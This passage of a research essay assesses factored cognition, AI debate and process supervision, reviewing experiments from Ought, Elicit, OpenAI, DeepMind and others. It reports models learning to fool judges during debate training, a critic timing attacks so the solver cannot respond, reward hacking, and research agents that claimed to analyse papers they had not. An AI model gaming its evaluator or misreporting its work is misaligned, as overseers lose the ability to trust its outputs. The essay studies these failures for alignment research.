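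They proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the tree. They left open whether most questions people care about have such evidence, and whether a human judge could tell that it was independent. Without stability, the protocol is still safe in the sense that lying brings no advantage, but it isn't much use if it can't establish true answers.

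### Should the proof change anyone's mind?

Barnes was impressed by the technical work and said so under the post. But she didn't think that it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She also found the title of the paper, which speaks of "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading, and believed that the authors were going to change it. (They seem not to have done so: *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still cites it under that title.)

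Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why she hadn't updated more. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case most other people who knew about the problem should still update. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

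Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, so this isn't a dispute between a proof and its critics. I think Barnes is more convincing than Pfau on what the proof means for the research bet. Showing that a liar needn't win was useful, but the plans work only if honest systems can show they are right about difficult questions.

Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes said the definition rules out any structure in which errors can accumulate, including a proof in which every step has to be correct. Irving pointed out that the argument has to be compact as well as stable, and that Alice has to know the correct answers to the claims she makes.

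Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that the problem may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She had come to think that her own honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. This is a concession to reading two by the person who ran the experiments. The second reason for hope is that a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. In the RSA example, a mathematician can quickly see whether a proposed lemma about primes is right but has no similar intuition about where the factors lie.

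Irving said that AISI hoped to start more experiments with human participants and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggested having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only they can see the book. They would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it's unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. AISI was also offering outside researchers grants of up to £200,000.

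### How fragile can an argument be?

Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, have since made the limit more precise. In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on it support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she cites 66 as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she has miscited at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of catching her. But if she cites only 50, a single miscited paper would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50.

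They measure this fragility with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Roughly, if Bob samples in the best way, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false subclaim. For a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For an argument in which all n steps have to be true, as in the 100-step example, ρ is n. Under their rules, Alice loses at once if her argument is more fragile than an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob samples a subclaim and the debate continues from there. If the tree has d levels, he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d repetitions are enough, up to a modest factor. For a two-thirds majority with 99 papers at every step and three levels, that is about 64 repetitions times the modest factor, compared with 970,299 checks to cover the whole tree.

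This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. It works on each individual question, whereas the earlier protocol worked only on average, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can use fundamentally fewer questions on the same tree if the only way to learn how a human would judge a statement is to ask. An argument of 100 essential steps, each resting on 100 more, therefore takes on the order of 10,000 questions under any protocol.

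That result is the best support for reading three, because it proves that no better rules exist under its assumptions, where before there was only a failure to find them. The assumptions leave a gap, though, because they say Bob can't sense which subclaims are dubious and learns only by asking. Li and colleagues wonder whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which is close to Barnes's second hope.

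### Tests with trained models

All of these results describe what happens if the players find good strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should focus on learning, because certifying an answer is different from training a model to produce it. The first attempts at training suggest that the difference is large.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (one to eight billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and some of the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, which is hard to reconcile with the limitations they list, including tiny models,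 shallow trees and unreliable rewards. They didn't test any arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the result is no evidence about obfuscation. It is weak evidence about whether such training can work, and they say it doesn't refute the protocol.

Simpler games have worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind had one model solve competition maths problems, a second criticise the solutions, and a third judge them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With the critic, accuracy rose higher and stayed there, closing about 45% of the gap to a solver trained on the true answers. But the critic resorted to capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Early runs also collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's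 replies.

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes the same pattern in a single set of training runs. Solutions improved even as a weak judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In one version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. More rounds may help. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) found deeper debates more resistant to this kind of manipulation, though it selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), found that debate beats a single adviser only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

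In both maths training experiments, the critic read the whole solution, and nobody split it into a tree. A competition solution is short enough for a good judge to check line by line, so a flaw is harder to miss than it would be among thousands of subclaims. The critics' behaviour still looks like the other half of the problem from 2020, in which a dishonest debater insists that a sound argument must be wrong somewhere. These judges could have recognised the false objections by reading more carefully, but that wouldn't help a judge who sees only one claim in 10,000.

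## Reading four: the question belongs to language models

In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 Latent Space interview, Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run its experiments with models instead of people if suitable models had existed in 2017. On this view, the people were stand-ins for models, and their results are a rough early estimate of something researchers can now measure directly. Ought is the obvious group to look at because it ran the human experiments and then spent years building trees of models.

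### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought (2020) next built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasts that depend on human judgment. A user asking whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade* could break the question into parts and attach probabilities and notes to them. Elicit then drew the resulting distribution and listed other beliefs that followed from it, so the user could spot inconsistencies. People did most of the thinking. Ought hoped that Elicit would learn from their steps until it could suggest whole decompositions for them to correct.

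Ought chose forecasting partly because the usual ways of training a model don't suit it. A model trained to imitate people probably won't get much better than they are, and a model trained on results needs them quickly, which a ten-year forecast rules out. Nine months after publishing the claim-tree results, Ought (2020) wrote that it therefore expected to need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate", and called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thought to machines.

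The focus on forecasting didn't last. Ought came to think that what forecasters mostly lacked was good research and reasoning, and it stopped developing Ergo, its programming library for forecasts. In Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, a post from December 2020, the group offered forecasters new features that used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, for jobs such as finding publications. When Byun and Stuhlmüller later described building Elicit in an essay for the OECD, they started with the release of GPT-3. (Jungwon Byun was Ought's chief operating officer.)

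By April 2022, Ought had a team of eight and worked only on Elicit, which had become an assistant for reviewing scientific literature (Ought, 2022). *The Plan for Elicit* (Ought, 2022) describes a workflow of about ten subtasks, including searching for papers, summarising each abstract as an answer to the user's question, extracting details such as the sample size, and looking for criticism in later papers. Ought studied how experts write reviews and gave each step to a model, rather than training one model on pairs of questions and finished reviews.

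GPT-3 could be unreliable even on small steps. When asked to summarise a single abstract in one sentence, it sometimes made up findings, even though it was given the whole abstract. Further training made the summaries more relevant but at first made the fabrication worse. Better training data then reduced the fabrication but didn't eliminate it.

Ought seems to have seen the human results as unfinished work that better models then superseded. It never described them as a refutation, and in January 2020 it expected larger trees and other changes to improve them. By 2022 it was calling Elicit's design an implementation of factored cognition, and by 2024 Stuhlmüller was saying that models could have done the experiments from the start. Ought doesn't appear to have published a full retrospective, so it's hard to tell whether any result with people would have changed its plans.

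Byun, writing on LessWrong as jungofthewon, called trading real-world examples for and against decomposition an "endless and uninteresting game". She was more interested in how alignment researchers could update on each other's results, and in what pre-registration would look like for them. Elicit would have been a good place to try this, but Ought's published milestones for it, which run to 2025, describe what the product would do and include no result that would count against decomposition.

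### Why supervise the steps?

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) sets out the argument behind Elicit's design. Process supervision, the alternative to end-to-end training, means splitting a task into steps that people understand, then training or checking each step separately. Ought argued that people can trust a process-based system for reasons beyond its test scores.

The argument starts with how end-to-end training shapes a system's parts. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go and chess without built-in rules, had all its networks trained together to pick winning moves. Its "dynamics network", which looks like a model of how the game unfolds, therefore need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise. If each part is trained separately for its own job, people can check whether it does that job.

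They can then reason from the parts to the whole. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its modules and the plan that connected them, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Ought wanted the same kind of grounds for trusting an answer when nobody can wait for the outcome, such as an answer about a policy's effects over several decades.

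All of this requires someone to break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought called this the fundamental problem in building a process-based system, and called the solution factored cognition. The argument for process supervision therefore still depends on the 2018 hypothesis.

Ought gave an example when it took questions in August 2022. A user asks whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. The question splits like this:

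- Were the participants blinded?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs are about placebos?
      - Does this paragraph say that there was one?
  - Did participants know which group they were in?
- Were the researchers blinded?

At the bottom of the decomposition, a model reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level and the phrases that support its answer. A person can check this output in seconds.

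The case for safety follows from the same structure. If training rewards a whole system for answers that look good, a sufficiently capable system may learn that fooling the evaluator is easier than being right. Ought wanted to avoid this by never optimising the parts jointly for a final score. It also hoped to use smaller models for the parts, because a smaller model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and to give them narrow tasks, which testers can attack more thoroughly. It didn't expect to eliminate end-to-end training, but thought reducing it would help.

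Someone in the discussion worried that the parts might be misaligned, and that the system they form might pursue something its users never meant. Using smaller models and narrower tasks is a reasonable response to the first worry, but it does much less to address the second. Suppose whoever wrote the double-blind tree forgot to ask whether participants knew their group, and the real pill's bitter taste gave it away. Every model could answer its question correctly and the verdict would still be wrong. Checking each paragraph wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the tree lacks the question that would expose it. Byrnes had made much the same point about teams of engineers.

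Ought wrote that one can almost always get better results on any single measure by training a system end to end, but that the system's parts then soon lose their separate meanings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems, then replaced them with end-to-end ones that worked much better. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. Ought thought it was still unclear which tasks would end up using process-based systems and which would use end-to-end ones. If early advanced systems caused trouble, it expected people to switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided someone had already learned how to build them.

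*Thoughts on process based supervision* discusses Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. Karnofsky cited Ought's post but said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. A January 2025 update adds that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

### Repairing a tree step by step

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) applied process supervision to questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a crude decomposition and runs it on papers for which experts have already written the correct answers. Ought's software, ICE, records every call to a language model and displays the calls as a tree, so the developer can open a failed step and read its exact input and output. The developer then splits that step further, rewrites its instructions or gives it more context, and runs everything again.

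The baseline was the method Elicit used at the time. One model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance, and a version of GPT-3 answered the question from the top paragraph alone. The table compares this baseline's accuracy with that of the best program for each question.

| Question | Baseline | After iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
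| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| What were the groups in each trial? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to its treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These are large improvements, but some of the test sets were small. In one, the program described 13 of 20 placebos correctly, compared with 5 for the baseline. Reppert and colleagues tested on held-out papers and say that they got their ideas for the placebo tree from a separate validation set. However, their diagnosis of the baseline covers 14 misclassified trials, the same number that the baseline got wrong among the 48 test trials, so they may have looked at the test errors before they finished the design.

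All 14 of those trials used a placebo, and the baseline had failed to pick the paragraph where this was clearest. Reppert and colleagues replaced the baseline with a tree with two branches. One branch followed the logic of a trial through a series of questions: what the groups were, whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and whether participants could have told which group they were in. The other branch checked every paragraph for evidence of a placebo and combined the answers.

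Almost all of the improvement came from checking every paragraph. Whenever the model following the logic of the trial found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that the participants might have known which group they were in, so it never reached a clear verdict. Asking what participants knew prevents errors in the double-blind tree, but it made this branch nearly useless.

They also tried a much simpler program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label". It classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, while the tree, with its many calls to a language model, classified 47 correctly. The tree was more useful on the harder question of describing the placebo, where the word search was correct for only 10% of placebos and putting the paper into a single prompt was correct for 30%.

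The work on adherence, meaning how well participants stuck to their treatment, helps separate the effect of splitting from everything else. Most of the baseline's errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph and then reporting that the paper didn't mention adherence. A better way of selecting paragraphs, which also passed on several instead of one, raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Worked examples from experts raised it to 70%. Two additional steps, pruning the selected paragraphs and adding missing context to each of them, both brought it down from 61% to 54%. (With 135 answers, differences of this size could partly be chance.)

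Finer splitting therefore deserves only some of the credit. The separate steps mainly helped the developers find the problem, because they could see that the program was choosing the wrong paragraphs rather than misreading the right ones. This is an advantage of inspectable systems, but it doesn't show that more splitting gives better answers.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that the program wasn't merely fitted to medical trials. Reppert and colleagues gave their program examples from research on language processing and tested it on 100 questions about that research. It beat the baseline by about as much as it had on the trials.

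### What the developers supplied

Relay players had to divide up puzzles they had only just seen, and claim-tree judges often faced arguments for false claims. Reppert and colleagues made both jobs easier. Developers who understood the whole task designed the tree, leaving the model only occasional choices, and nobody tried to mislead the models. Stuhlmüller had warned in 2018 that isolated workers might not come up with the program for a task, and here people with full context wrote it.

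The developers also always had the correct answers. Without them, a developer could still read every step, but would find it much harder to tell which trees had gone wrong. Process supervision is supposed to be most valuable for questions whose answers nobody can check, and on those questions developers would lose their most useful guide. The method might still work if a tree developed on checkable questions also handles similar ones that can't be checked. The test on language-processing papers is a small step toward testing this.

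Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions were fairly simple, even with hundreds of calls to a model, and mostly helped the model make better use of long documents. That advantage should shrink as models get better at reading long documents unaided. The study's measurements are much clearer than the relay's. They are good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis but little evidence for or against the middle form. Reppert and colleagues expected models eventually to design, debug and repair the trees themselves, which would be a far better test.

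### Can a product test the hypothesis?

A popular product is not much evidence for factored cognition. People might like Elicit because it searches well or because the underlying models improved, and they might like it just as much if a single model did everything in one go. In 2022, a reader of a post by Ought suggested focusing less on a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems. In August of that year, someone else asked why Ought considered its approach better than working directly on alignment.

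Ought replied that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make money and would pursue a product only as far as doing so furthered aligned reasoning. Its approach relied on steps that people endorse, so it needed users who care about good reasoning and have hard problems to solve. It thought that alignment research would eventually have to move from theory to practice anyway. It also wanted Elicit to show that a system with inspectable steps could be the best tool for certain complex tasks. Other developers would then copy it out of self-interest, even if they didn't care about safety.

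Ought conceded much of the objection, though. It accepted that the features users want most may teach researchers nothing new about alignment, and that the best solution to some product problems could be a larger model. It sometimes worried about using decomposition where it wasn't needed, but thought this was probably fine because finding out where decomposition is useful or necessary was part of the research.

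The existence proof is the most convincing part of the reply, but it requires a comparison with an end-to-end system on the same tasks, which user numbers can't provide. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, and users reported saving an hour or two a week. Ought said it would probably run a more formal evaluation, such as a randomised trial, at some point. *Iterated Decomposition* came closer to the necessary comparison because it measured a tree against simpler uses of a model.

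Ought also guessed that a for-profit company would find it harder to balance research against the product. About a year later, Elicit became what Ought describes as an independent public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. According to Latent Space, it left Ought in September 2023 with $9 million in initial funding.

### Elicit's agents

The new company continued some research on supervision. In 2024 it reported that GPT-3.5 could judge debaters that ran on GPT-4o, a considerably more capable model. This gives some support to the idea that a supervisor can be weaker than the systems it supervises. But a single judge normally follows a whole debate, so the result doesn't show whether several judges could divide the work.

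In the spring of 2025, Elicit began to rebuild its product around agents, which are models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its founders described the result in The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview. Byun said they had spent much of the previous year working out how to keep the process transparent without giving up the models' power and flexibility. Their solution was a small programming language in which an agent writes a program, for example to screen papers and then extract data from them. Elicit runs the program exactly as written, so paper 9,999 of 10,000 goes through the same process as paper 5.

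Stuhlmüller explained why this matters by describing an informal test from that week. He and his colleagues asked several research agents, including Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. By his account, the answer at this point tends to be that they didn't do what they were told. He attributed this to outcome-based training, since nobody who read only the finished report would have noticed. This is an anecdote from a company about its competitors, but it describes a failure that checking the process would catch.

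Elicit's products still rest on inspectable steps, but they offer less than Ought had hoped for in 2022. Running a program as written ensures that a step happened for every paper, but not that the model reasoned well within it. Ought had also hoped to build systems from small models with little room for hidden knowledge. Elicit now relies on powerful general models, and Stuhlmüller says that these all learn from outcomes. Elicit has moved closer to the original idea in one respect, because an agent now decides how to split the task, as Reppert and colleagues had hoped.

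Stuhlmüller joked that he and his colleagues were "young and naive" when they decided it was better to know that answers are correct for the right reasons. He believes the justification has largely held up, but considers it an open question how much of the remedy is checking the process rather than checking the outputs better.

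## What model-run trees have shown since 2020

Several other groups have built trees of models, and some have compared them with a single model. Three details help in judging whether a result is evidence for factored cognition. The first is who split the task, because if the researchers did, the experiment tests only whether the models can carry out the split. The second is how well the same model does alone with equal compute, because a tree that uses ten times as much compute may win for that reason alone. The third is whether a person could check each step, because that is what made trees attractive for safety.

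### Books and sums

An OpenAI team that Christiano had helped to manage made an early large-scale attempt. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at once, so the team used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of neighbouring summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book.

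People supervised the summarization without reading the books. For a given step, they saw only the text the model had received, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. Training rewarded each step separately, with no reward passed between steps. This is the kind of process supervision Ought argued for a year later. Having people read a whole book for each data point would have cost more than 50 times as much.

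For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's were significantly worse on average and often read like lists of events.

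Splitting the text directly caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss love or resentment that builds up through details too minor for any chapter summary. Ought had encountered the same difficulty with the film review about Ruth.

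Mistakes also accumulated on the way up the tree, and whole-book summaries scored well below any of the individual steps. Training on the full tree worked no better than training on one small part of it.

This supports reading one, because several of the possible excuses for Ought's results don't apply here. These workers had trained on the task and never got tired. But the rule for cutting up the books was crude, and Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of splitting might prevent some of the errors. They also had no single model to compare with, partly because it would have needed a very large context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). The low ratings may therefore reflect the difficulty of summarising a novel as well as the quality lost by splitting it up.

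EleutherAI, a research collective, did make the comparison, on arithmetic. One task was to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When the prompt contained examples worked out one operation at a time, GPT-3 got 66% right at the lowest level of nesting, against 15% when it had to answer immediately. At three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%. EleutherAI also padded the immediate version with blank tokens, so that the model did as much computation before answering as it did in the step-by-step version. The padding slightly lowered accuracy, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

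In that task GPT-3 wrote all its steps in one text and could see everything it had written. A task with functions defined in terms of other functions came closer to factored cognition, because separate calls to GPT-3 worked out which values were needed and then combined them. Accuracy was 22% against 3% at one level, and only 0.9% against zero at three. (In three of the published worked examples, one of the values passed up from below is wrong, although the calculation then uses the right one. If GPT-3 saw these examples, they may have taught it to ignore its inputs.)

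EleutherAI also tried word problems, in which the solver has to decide what to calculate. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% on questions with five options, barely better than guessing. It could follow steps it was given, at least for a while, but worked examples didn't help it work out the steps itself.

### A million moves without an error

By 2025 a small model could follow laid-out steps for far longer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of differently sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier research, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost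 completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues had each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose a single move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system made new calls for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

The voting does most of the work. Suppose each worker is right with probability p and there is one tempting wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s moves right is

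(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With short answers, errors occurred on the order of once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, requiring a one-vote lead gives practically no chance of a perfect run, a two-vote lead gives about a 35% chance, and a three-vote lead gives about 99.9%. The full run used a three-vote lead and finished without a wrong move.

This calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but copies of one model often don't. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong than chance would produce. They reduced the number by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from a worker whose reasoning had gone wrong. Even then, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

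Voting on every step works well against slips like the bad line in the longest chain of Ought's relay, provided that each step has a right answer and workers are more likely to give it than any wrong one. Many steps in Ought's claim trees did not meet this condition, because most judges believed false claims.

Meyerson and colleagues did not test how a single model would do at equal cost, but used a cost formula to argue that giving each worker a larger piece of the task would be impractical, because votes count as agreeing only if workers produce exactly the same moves. At an error rate of one in 1,000, their formula implies that giving each worker 10,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by more than 10,000. But giving each worker 1,000 moves would less than double it, if errors didn't become more frequent in longer answers. How finely to split a task therefore depends on how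 reliable the workers are, and better models can take larger pieces.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied both the strategy and the split, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they acknowledged that ordinary code solves the puzzle. The experiment is therefore a much larger and noisier version of Derek Elkins's 2018 demonstration with the lambda calculus. In preliminary tests on multiplying large numbers, they let models choose the splits and called the results promising. They left open whether some important problems have no such split, or have one that is infeasible to find.

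### When the model chooses the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split a long text. They store the text in a programming environment and tell the model little more than the text's length and how to access it. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, and this code can call other models on whatever pieces it selects. In the main experiments, GPT-5 split the text and the cheaper GPT-5 mini handled the pieces.

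The table separates the benefit of working through code from the benefit of delegating to other models. The figures are percentages, except for the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in the last row.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no delegation | One level of delegation | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
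| Labelling and counting nearly every line | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 on its own did badly in the first two rows, largely because the text could exceed its context window. Most of the improvement came from reading the text through code, and delegation added little. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 64% and 94% on these tasks once it could keep the text in a file.

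Delegation raised the scores in the last two rows. On the counting task, the score rose from 36% to 56%, while the average cost per question rose only from $0.37 to $0.43. On the task with pairs, the average cost fell from $0.69 to $0.33. GPT-5 alone was cheaper, at about $0.15, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with two or three times that budget. The samples were small, with 50 counting questions and 20 about pairs.

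These results are among the best for factored cognition since 2020, because a model found a split that helped at similar cost. The split was not hard to find, though, since whether one line belongs in a category rarely depends on the next line. In this respect, the task is more like estimating the weight of the world's beards than solving an exercise from the middle of a textbook.

A harder test used long problems made of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% when it could write code and delegate, but the effect varied by subject. Scores rose from 53.6% to 86.7% in logic and from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to decompose the problems, scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, both above the scores for the model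 alone.

This is the clearest evidence so far on Stuhlmüller's worry that isolated workers might not come up with the right program. The mathematical problems could be split, and splitting them properly helped a little, but a model far more capable than GPT-3 usually failed to find the split and did much worse for trying. (The gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret, since the model may have solved those problems mainly by running code.)

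Deeper trees can also add new errors. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, extra levels of delegation often lowered its scores, because its programming mistakes reappeared at every level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the experiments with two other open models. On a version of the counting task with shorter texts, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level of delegation and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2's apparent rise from zero to 42.1% with one level is hard to trust because, according to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers in an early run that scored zero but presented them in the wrong format.

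One of DeepSeek's failures shows how a worker can miss the purpose of a question. The task was to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text. DeepSeek did this perfectly when it worked alone, but with two levels of delegation it once replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang ran each condition only once on 20 samples, and many of the other failures also involved formatting, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

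Theoretical results on depth are more optimistic. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) compares models that open a fresh context for each subproblem with models that write one continuous chain of reasoning. If the text in view at any moment can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a single chain can solve only problems in P, roughly those a computer can solve quickly, while deep recursion can solve problems in EXPTIME, which also includes problems that take exponentially long. Like the original theorem about debate, this result describes what the right model could do but doesn't show that training would find it.

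*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies the learning problem directly, using a model that is given only its current subproblem and returns only the answer. It claims that such models generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of problems. If this holds up outside controlled settings, it would be a reason to split problems up even when context windows are long.

A person can read the code and every delegated question in these trees, but Zhang and colleagues did not train their models to keep the steps visible. They improved a small model by training it on 1,000 selected transcripts from a larger one, and trained another model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. A recursive model trained this way still delegates parts of a question, as in factored cognition, but lacks the safeguard that Ought saw in training each part separately.

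### The same budget for one model

Many comparisons between teams of models and single models let the team use more reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both sides the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. They tested models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that required several linked facts.

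The team closest to a decomposition tree had a planner that split the question into roughly independent subtasks, workers that solved them in parallel, and a final model that combined the answers. With 1,000 tokens, the team averaged 36.9% and the single model averaged 41.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the team averaged 39.9% and the single model 42.6%. The team was ahead only with 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning. Teams whose members worked in sequence tended to explore more possibilities and drift from the question.

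Tran and Kiela also argue from theory that a team of workers can't outperform a single model that makes perfect use of the full context. Everything the workers pass to each other is derived from that context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the context does.

Messages between workers can't add information to the original context, but this doesn't refute factored cognition, which is a proposal for workers who can't make perfect use of what they read. RSA-2048 determines its prime factors, so a message stating one of them adds no information in this sense, yet it would be far more useful than the number itself. Tran and Kiela accept that splitting the work may help when a model uses its context poorly. When they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team working in sequence beat the single model.

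The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. They are evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis for questions short enough for one model to consider everything at once.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and found that whether teams outperformed a single agent depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%. On planning in the game Minecraft, the single agent averaged 56.8%, and every kind of team scored lower, between 17.0% and 34.6%. Teams were also slightly worse at fixing software.

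An example from the planning task shows what went wrong. To craft a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instant and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. In the financial tasks, by contrast, agents could search different sources at the same time, and each search produced something the others needed.

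Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of working rounds, which is fairer than most comparisons but does not make their costs equal. They found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. Their statistical model explains only around 37% of the variation in scores, so the threshold is a rough guide. If the pattern continues, though, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as single models improve.

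### Workers with hours instead of minutes

Single models have improved very quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Sixteen hours is at the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

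With a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-4 would have been a less capable worker than Ought's hypothetical assistants, who had 15 minutes each. A sixteen-hour horizon is 64 times as long as those assistants had. Someone who wants a few hours of competent work done no longer has to divide it among workers who each understand very little of it. This removes much of the practical reason for small tasks. It also makes the strong form of the hypothesis harder to satisfy, because the tree now has to match a much more capable single model.

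Giving each worker more time makes trees smaller. About 160 workers with 16 hours each could do as much thinking as the 10,101 workers in Ought's hypothetical tree, and most of them would understand a large part of the problem. This would weaken Byrnes's objection that nobody sees how the parts interact.

Supervision doesn't get easier in the same way. A human who had 15 minutes to check a step in 2018 still has 15 minutes, but the step may now contain two days of work. If people have to split it into pieces they can check, they face the original problem again. If they trust the model with the whole step, they need another way to tell whether it did the work properly. The bet assumed workers with minutes of attention partly because the supervisor would have only minutes, which is still true.

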